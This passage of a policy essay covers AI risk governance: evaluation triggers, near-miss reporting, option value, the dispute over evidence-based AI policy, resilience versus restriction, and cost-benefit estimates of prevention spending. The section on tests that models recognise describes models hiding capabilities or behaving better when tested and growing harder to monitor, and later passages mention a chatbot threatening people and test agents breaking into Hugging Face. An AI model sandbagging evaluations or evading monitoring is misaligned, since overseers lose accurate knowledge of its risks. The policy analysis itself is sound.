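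Lower thresholds bring more false alarms. Suppose that five in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be real. If every alarm stopped development for six months, companies would soon, and reasonably, demand a higher threshold. But if each alarm led only to a two-week review by outsiders, the 14 reviews would be worth doing to catch nearly all the dangerous models.

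It therefore makes sense to attach a light, reversible consequence to a low threshold and to reserve burdensome ones for a high threshold. Having to report a near miss is about as light as a consequence can be. Aviation shows that a regulator can cope with the volume. Pilots, controllers and others send about 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system that NASA runs, partly because pilots who report promptly can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. GovAI proposes testing a similar protection for AI developers. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape liability for negligence by reporting it.

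### Tests that models recognise

A trigger can also fail because the measurement is wrong. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do, so the indicator stays low while the danger rises.

Karnofsky recommends that testers work hard to get the best performance from a model by trying different prompts, giving it more tools and training it further. This helps when a model merely needs better instructions, but is less certain to work when it deliberately holds back. The problem may be growing, since the Commission's November questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

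One answer is to add indicators that don't depend on how a model behaves in a test, such as incidents in ordinary use. This is another reason to collect near misses. SB 53's rule on deception provides such an indicator to some extent, because it applies outside tests designed to provoke deception, but someone still has to detect the deception.

Anthropic's way of assigning the burden of proof also helps. If a model seems to recognise when it is being tested, the developer can't be confident that it is below the threshold, so the safeguards apply. But if every new model recognises tests, they will all set off the trigger, and it will no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. That is acceptable when the trigger only adds a filter on questions about weapons. A rule that paused development on the same basis would amount to a permanent halt, and people who want one should argue for it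 openly.

### Pressure to move the threshold

People tend to revise their idea of what is alarming as AI improves. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the conditions someone might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that AI has now met or nearly met all of them, and that companies should pause as if they had committed to do so.

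This is a weak reason to pause. Nobody made the commitment, and conditions written in 2020 would have been vague because few people had seen such models. For example, a chatbot that tells one lie in a contrived test would meet a condition about behaviour that looks deceptive. But the post describes a real danger, the same normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

SB 53 makes companies explain their changes, which is a modest protection. Delaying any loosening of a trigger would be a stronger one. A company could tighten a trigger at once, but a looser version would apply only to models whose training began at least a year later, so the company couldn't relax a trigger for a model that was about to reach it. Companies would need an exception for plainly mistaken thresholds, and someone outside the company should have to approve it.

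Some dangers have no threshold that anyone can defend. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments fit poorly with risks that build up through many small incidents, including most harm to shared knowledge. A trigger could still require a government to hold a public review if, say, people's ability to tell real recordings from fakes fell by three points in two years. That threshold would be fairly arbitrary, but a review does little damage if it is wrong.

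### Rivals with different triggers

Triggers that companies adopt separately put the most careful company at a disadvantage. Karnofsky proposes an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitment if a rival that isn't keeping a similar commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes signing less risky, but if every company has one, their commitments all last only until one reckless competitor catches up. Anthropic's 2026 revision used similar reasoning, and Tan's model of an AI race shows why a company might think it had no choice.

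A legal trigger that applies to every developer in a large market avoids much of this. The EU's rules already bind American companies that sell their models there. New York and Illinois have largely copied California's definition, so a company will face similar rules in all three states, though the shared threshold is too high. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

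None of these laws controls what a Chinese company does in China. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers have urged European leaders to support it. Rivals who can't check each other's tests would find it very hard to agree to pause at the same threshold. They could more easily start by agreeing on what counts as a near miss and whom to call about one, since neither agreement would require any country to slow down.

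## When to act before harm is clear

A trigger determines what happens once a model becomes dangerous enough to meet it. Governments also have to decide how much to do before then, when the danger may turn out not to exist. For decades before AI made this kind of decision pressing, lawyers, economists and technology scholars argued about it, mostly in connection with pollution.

### The precautionary principle

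The precautionary principle holds that doubt about a harm is no excuse for ignoring it. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anybody disagrees with this, but governments can't use it to decide how much to spend on a danger that has a 5 percent chance of being real.

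The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes a risky activity. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998, takes this position. A regulator who applied it literally would keep a new frontier model off the market until its developer had shown it was safe. Anthropic followed a mild version when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

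The law professor Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from side effects but leaves some of them ill for longer. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects birds but may expose people to malaria. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Germany's later decision to close its nuclear plants is a plausible example, since it led the country to burn more fossil fuel.

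This objection to the strong form is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the weak form. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, a government may reasonably choose the policy with the least bad worst case, provided the policy doesn't cost too much or create a catastrophic risk of its own. People who want to halt frontier AI and people who want to win the race both claim to be avoiding the worst case, so even this rule won't settle their argument.

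### Irreversible harm and sunk costs

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave an economic reason for restraint when a decision can't be undone. Their argument doesn't depend on risk aversion.

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide in ten years. Flooding it now would bring benefits of 10 during the first decade. After that, the reservoir will be worth either 40 more than the valley or 40 less, with equal probability, and by then the government will know which. Flooding now is worth 10 on average, because the later gains and losses cancel. Waiting is worth 20 on average, because the government can flood the valley if the reservoir turns out to be worth more and keep the valley if it doesn't. A conventional calculation leaves out the value of waiting and recommends flooding now.

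Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as the gain from choosing after the facts are in:

option value = expected value of the better choice − value of the choice that is better on average

In the example this is 20 − 0, or 20. It can't be negative, because a government that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done anyway.

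The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, whereas a developer that holds one back for three months can still release it later. But the OECD's account of option value stresses that delay has this value only if someone learns something in the meantime. A three-month delay might be worth a great deal if someone tests the model during it, but would be worth nothing otherwise.

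Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. This is less true of AI, because some facts about a frontier model come out only when somebody builds and tests it, and others only when a law makes its developer disclose them.

Policies can be irreversible too. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how such sunk costs favour waiting, while irreversible damage favours acting. In his example, a government expects a $2 billion policy to prevent $2.5 billion of damage, so conventional analysis recommends adopting it at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage per ton is 50 percent higher or 50 percent lower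 than it thought. Waiting until then is slightly better, because it saves $1.33 billion on average, since the government pays later and perhaps not at all, and allows $1.24 billion of extra damage.

If the pollutant decays half as fast, the extra damage rises to $1.49 billion, and the government should act now. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If the damage per ton could turn out to be either zero or double the estimate, the advantage of waiting grows from about $90 million to about $500 million, even though the worst case is worse. Waiting helps only if the damage turns out to be zero, because the government then avoids a wasted expense. If the damage turns out to be double, the government adopts the policy anyway.

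That conclusion suits a slow pollutant much better than AI. In Pindyck's model, the government always learns the truth on schedule, and its late policy always stops further emissions, although the accumulated pollution keeps doing damage as it slowly decays. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that the truth will come out in time or that a late response will work at all.

Pindyck also considers policies that a government can partly undo. With the same figures, if cancelling the policy after ten years recovered 80 percent of its cost, acting now would be better than waiting by about $30 million. This is a good argument for starting with rules that a legislature can repeal without much waste.

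### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a young technology is usually easy to change, but nobody can foresee which of its effects will matter. Once the effects are obvious, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is usually slow and expensive. For example, a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century worried mainly about dust from untarred roads. People understood how cars affected cities only after they had built cities around them.

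Collingridge wanted governments to favour technologies and decisions that remain easy to correct, so that mistakes would do little damage. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, comparing it to other systems where small failures can spread quickly. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders may stop a virus that has barely spread, but it does little once the virus is everywhere. Option value is a reason to wait, and both effects can be real, since a government may lose effective ways to intervene while it learns more about the risk.

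Kolt and colleagues want early rules that officials can adapt. The EU's AI Act allows some of its provisions to change without new legislation, but it doesn't specify what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this omission is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything.

The dilemma is also a tendency more than a law. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and drivers everywhere came to depend on leaded petrol, but governments eventually banned it. The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Late control was possible in that case, but it took nearly a century, and lead harmed a great many children in the meantime.

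### What it costs to wait

A simple calculation brings these arguments together. Suppose that a government can remove a danger now at a cost of C, or wait for a warning. The cost of waiting depends on five more quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- L is the loss if nobody prevents it.
- w is the chance of a timely warning.
- k is the cost of late action as a multiple of C.
- e is the chance that late action succeeds.

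On average, the government can then expect:

cost of waiting = p[w(kC + (1 − e)L) + (1 − w)L]

Let L be 1,000, C be 10, p be 5 percent and k be 2. Suppose first that w is 80 percent and e is 90 percent. If the danger is real and a warning comes, late action costs 20 and leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, for an expected cost of 120. If the danger is real and no warning comes, the government loses 1,000. Weighting these by 80 and 20 percent gives an expected cost of 296 if the danger is real. The chance that it is real is 5 percent, so the expected cost of waiting is 14.8. Acting now costs 10, so it is the better choice.

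If w and e are both 95 percent, however, waiting costs about 5.8, so the government should wait. The chance of getting a warning and then responding successfully is now 90 percent, up from 72 percent in the previous case. With these figures, if w and e are equal, waiting costs less only when both are above about 90 percent.

The extra expense of acting late matters little by comparison. Raising k from 2 to 5 in the second case raises the cost of waiting only to about 7.3. So people who would rather wait need to show that warnings will come and that late responses will work, not just that a late response would be affordable.

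Nobody has measured w or e for AI. In the earlier illustration, an event had a 26 percent chance of completing all six steps that lead to better protection. If that were the chance of a successful late response here, the loss from waiting would be about 38. The 26 percent figure was only illustrative, but the true chance would have to be more than three times as high for waiting to make sense.

Disagreement about p, the chance that the danger is real, also matters. Acting is better if p is above 3.4 percent in the first case and above 8.6 percent in the second. In the forecasting study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 20 percent or more. If they agreed on everything else in the example, better warnings would not change whether either of them should act.

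For someone who puts p at 0.1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.3 in the first case. That person would reject a measure that imposes a loss of 10 but should accept an equally effective one that imposes a loss of 0.2.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the choice as all or nothing, assumes that early action always works, and leaves out false alarms. The table shows how changing some of these assumptions affects the answer. The early chances are w = 0.8 and e = 0.9 unless the row gives other values.

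| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14.8 |
| Spending 1 on preparation raises w and e to 0.95 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Early action fails one time in ten | 15 | 14.8 |
| Acting also delays benefits worth 10 | 20 | 15.6 |
| w and e are 0.95, but a quarter of harmless cases cause a false alarm | 10 | 10.6 |

The cheapest option in the table is to prepare and then wait. A government could pay for monitoring and an emergency plan without restricting any model, and respond if the danger appeared. This result depends on the example's generous assumption about how effective the preparation would be.

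Early measures are more likely to fail than late ones because the people designing them know less. If early measures fail often enough, acting early loses its advantage even when warnings are unreliable. Delayed benefits can also remove that advantage. If a pause would postpone a useful medicine by a year, C should include that loss. In the table, late action also delays benefits, at twice the cost.

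In the last row, false alarms favour acting early because a government that waits may respond to a mistaken warning and spend 20 for nothing. The original formula omits this expense and sets the cost of waiting at zero if the danger isn't real. Officials could avoid the expense by checking alarms before responding, but they might then ignore a real one.

The formula's most important omission is that regulation can produce information. The formula gives w the same value whatever the government does, much as Arrow and Fisher assumed that knowledge would improve regardless of what was decided. If a reporting law makes warnings more likely, adopting this small measure early improves the later decision about a larger one. Most of the recent dispute over evidence and AI concerns measures of this kind.

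### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to act early or wait.

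Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's broad AI safety bill, in 2024, saying that rules on AI had to rest on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, complaining that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that a "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of risk.

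*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a government can't simply wait for the evidence, because the available evidence is biased. Companies know most about their own failures and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened people. Researchers find it easier to study a model's test scores than its effects on a society. Many also work for AI companies or have taken money from them.

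Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", although the US surgeon general had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The comparison shows that demanding more evidence can be a way of stalling, but not that it always is. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause a catastrophe.

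They also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including jobs at or stakes in AI companies. The group later added a notice that several members had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these affiliations, but they don't make its argument wrong.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, while a process rule limits how it does things, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will reduce the ignorance.

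They propose 15 process measures, such as registering frontier models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025. Britain and the United States each had only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

Requiring documentation could also correct a bad incentive. A company's lawyers may advise engineers not to write down that a product is dangerous, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. If every developer must keep such records, a company gains less by staying ignorant. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, so a company that had done less would look negligent. No country or bloc they examined had adopted this.

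The distinction is not always as clear as the food example suggests. A rule requiring an outside assessment before release is about process, but it may delay a model for months if only three firms can do the assessment. Casper and colleagues reply that such burdens are generally lighter than those of substantive rules, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. This reply is convincing for large developers such as OpenAI or Google, but less so for a small company.

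They also consider the fear that reports will lead to stricter laws later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The remaining dispute is mainly about what to do while the evidence is still coming in.

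### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restriction. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models.

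Their practical objection is that knowledge of how to build AI has already spread and training costs keep falling, so a government would need ever harsher surveillance to enforce such limits. Restriction could also make society more vulnerable. If most businesses relied on two or three approved models, a flaw in one would affect all its users at once, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights of a restricted model leaked, a society that had counted on secrecy would have few other defences.

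Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe has neither past cases nor a known set of outcomes to work from. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

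This is a reasonable way to choose among policies, but the choice still depends on p. A government that declines to restrict a dangerous technology is betting that the danger is unlikely, that a warning will come, or that the damage will be bearable.

Resilience can make waiting much safer. If better defences cut L from 1,000 to 500 in the first example, the cost of waiting falls from 14.8 to 7.8, which is less than the cost of acting if the cost of the defences is left out. This works for a cyberattack or an epidemic that society can recover from, but far less well for human extinction. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can keep up even against human attackers, since some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against.

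Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution will catch a misbehaving AI system early. A business would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at lesser tasks, and would soon stop using one that broke rules to finish a task. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this argument well, because the agents were taking a test and nobody had given them important work. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI then changed its practices, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

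Their emphasis had shifted by late 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They criticise technologists who ignore this, and also people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to shield them from AI. In one of their examples, AI may find drugs faster, but patients won't benefit much unless somebody also finds a way to run drug trials faster.

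Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They also plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, because success might be an early warning that AI was about to speed up its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

Both camps now take rapid progress seriously and want to know sooner if it becomes dangerous. They disagree most about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that releasing powerful models widely would strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. No compromise removes that conflict, but a government could reduce the harm from a wrong choice by delaying the release of an unusually dangerous model while outsiders test it, because a release,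 unlike a delay, can't be reversed.

### What both sides can accept early

Narayanan and Kapoor describe some policies as "no regret", because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. Several match the process measures that Casper and colleagues want:

- requiring developers to report incidents;
- protecting employees who expose wrongdoing;
- making frontier developers publish basic facts about their models and safeguards;
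- employing government staff who can evaluate AI;
- making it safer for outside researchers to test models.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises what AI researchers from around the world agree on, also supports transparency and reporting that generates evidence. All five measures impose little burden compared with a pause, and a legislature could repeal them. They also improve the chance of a timely warning without requiring anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

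People can agree on a list and still disagree about its details. The two sides might want different thresholds for an incident report, and companies will want more secrecy than researchers do. Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, but someone would still have to decide what to redact.

These measures also improve warnings more than responses. In the model, raising the chance of a warning (w) from 80 to 95 percent, while the chance that late action works (e) stays at 90 percent, lowers the loss from waiting from 14.8 to about 8.2. But if late action works only half the time, the loss is 26 even if a warning is certain. A government that relies on reports therefore needs a way to act on them, such as a threshold agreed in advance or a proposal ready for the next policy window.

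Preparing to stop AI development is harder to agree on. Barnett and Scher have a good case for building their "off switch" now, because it leaves the option to stop open without obliging anyone to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that the monitoring it needs would concentrate power even if nobody ever ordered a halt. A narrower version should be easier to accept, in which each developer would have to show, in a drill that outsiders watch, that it can promptly shut down its own agents.

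## How prevention is funded

A government can agree that a safety measure is worthwhile but never fund it. Elections are one likely reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for cleaning up after disasters but not for preparing for them.

"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties with records of federal spending and disaster damage. Storms, floods, fires and other natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood defences.

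Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual flood risk and a president's general popularity should not distort the result. When a county's relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

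Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not money for clearing a town's debris. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so impatience doesn't explain the pattern well.

Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They found that spending 1 percent more reduced later damage by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar, in one cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent.

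The $15 figure is imprecise. Repeating the calculation at each end of the 95 percent margin of error gives about $3 and $27, though even $3 is a good return. The figure is also an average, so the next dollar would save less if officials had already built the most useful defences. And it comes from levees and similar works against familiar hazards, so it is weak evidence about the return on AI safety spending.

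### Whether voters object to prevention

Later studies suggest that voters like prevention but often don't notice it or doubt that it will work. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief.

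Gilens and colleagues also found support for prevention in actual votes, where people can be less generous than in surveys. Voters had approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, a slightly higher share than for referendums in general. These findings can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's because the survey told people what each governor had done, whereas few real voters could name a prevention project, such as a levee, that their president had funded.

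*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023) describes a similar experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. Voters there valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief, but they expected prevention to fail more often. They became more willing to reward prevention after seeing several examples of its success.

Evidence from real elections remains discouraging. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans in France protected town budgets from disasters but did not help mayors win re-election. In California, officials temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that this brought incumbents no overall benefit, and only a modest one where insurance had been less of a problem beforehand.

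A big disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood protection in their own state. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top priority. The survey questions differed, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

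### The preparedness paradox

When prevention succeeds, nothing happens, and people may decide that there was never much danger, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Before 2000, American businesses and governments spent roughly $100 billion fixing software that might have treated the year 2000 as 1900. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a hoax. They had one good argument, that countries such as Italy had done far less and also had little trouble, but those countries had benefited from software that others had already fixed.

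Even open-minded voters and finance ministers learn very little from a period without disasters. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 90 percent with the safeguard and 82 percent without it, so a quiet decade multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by only about 1.1.

Unlike flood engineers, AI developers can run the same model many times with and without a safeguard and count how often the model escapes. Publishing these comparisons would give politicians something to take credit for, although a safeguard that works in tests may still fail outside them.

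### Panic and neglect

Health officials often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect. The United States spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001, and each later outbreak brought another burst of emergency money.

| Outbreak | Emergency money from Congress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | $6.1 billion | December 2005 and June 2006 |
| Swine flu | $7.65 billion | June 2009 |
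| Ebola | $5.4 billion | December 2014 |
| Zika | $1.1 billion | September 2016 |
| COVID-19 | About $4.6 trillion, mostly economic relief | 2020 and 2021 |

The bird flu funding is the encouraging case, because Congress provided it before any pandemic had started. Much of it paid for vaccine production and antiviral drugs. President George W. Bush requested the money two months after Hurricane Katrina, which helped because politicians in Washington did not want to look unprepared again.

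In quieter years, the routine budget shrank. The main federal grant that helps states prepare for health emergencies fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, a drop of about half after inflation. Emergency money also came late. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika in February 2016, and Congress took more than seven months to provide a smaller sum. In the meantime, his officials diverted money meant for Ebola.

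The cycle continued after COVID-19. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. A World Bank fund for pandemic preparedness, founded the same year, had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2023, although experts had estimated the shortfall at about $10.5 billion a year. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The department's leaders openly distrusted the technology, so forgetfulness can't fully explain that decision.

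One economic estimate puts the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If such a pandemic has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, measures that cut the chance to 0.8 percent would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Biden's request came to less than $18 billion a year.

### How Jones values protection from AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also compares AI risk to COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by staying at home to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Jones argues that a comparable effort may be justified if AI poses at least as great a danger.

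US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. They derive such figures largely from choices that trade money against small risks, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

That would be the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may remove only part of it. Jones's rule for the best level of spending therefore has three terms:

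spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

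His full model covers ten years, with a single chance of extinction at the end. In the main case the risk is 1 percent, and half of it would remain however much was spent. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Over the decade this totals 1.58 years of GDP and removes about two-thirds of the removable risk (1 − 0.5^1.58), which lowers the overall risk from 1 to 0.67 percent.

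The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1 percent | Nothing |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2% |
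| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% |

Spending falls if money is much less effective than in the main case, because people get too little for it, and also if money is much more effective, because they need less of it.

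Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of them, but in a third it was zero. The average mostly reflects the ranges he chose, such as a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Nobody has measured the risk or how effective the spending would be.

### Where the case for spending fails

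In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. Under his other main assumptions, the risk must be at least about 0.24 percent for this to hold. If the risk is instead kept at 1 percent, spending a year's GDP must remove at least about 15 percent of the removable risk.

The median sceptic in the forecasting study put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent, so a person with that view would spend nothing. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Putting 5 percent into his model gives spending of about a third of GDP, more than any democracy is likely to spend on a danger it hasn't yet seen.

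But the zeros are poor evidence against small programmes. If spending a year of US GDP, roughly $30 trillion, would remove half the removable risk, the model's smooth curve implies that the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.02 percent of that risk. A few well-chosen measures, such as better containment of models under test, could plausibly remove much more.

The model has the opposite problem with large programmes. One percent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, enough to employ 300,000 researchers at $1 million each. AI safety has far fewer researchers than that, and a government that tried to hire that many next year would waste a lot of money. A better plan would be to raise spending quickly for as long as new projects seemed useful.

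*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also reaches a high figure. It finds that at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. This assumes the payment removes the danger completely, so the figure is closer to a maximum price for safety than to a sensible budget.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and ignores its incentives to help them. This is a reason to lower the estimate of the risk, though by an unknown amount. Jones's method doesn't depend on there being a superintelligence, since he also counts the risk from people who might use AI to make a virus.

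### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask for much less money. They argue against relying on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. A government that followed an extreme form of this view might demand huge sacrifices from living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote it out. They think the interests of people alive today already justify far more prevention.

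Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people:

1. A package of measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would cut the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, this would save an average of about 181,500 American lives.
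4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it by 7 percent a year, leaves $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its cost even with these cautious values. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point cut in the risk more realistic. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. If the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, with the other cautious values unchanged, the benefits would be less than the cost.

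The second step is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the world and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but the estimate is based on judgement rather than measurement.

Pandemic measures also account for most of the package. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, roughly $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI. The package as a whole could therefore be good value even if the AI measures achieved nothing.

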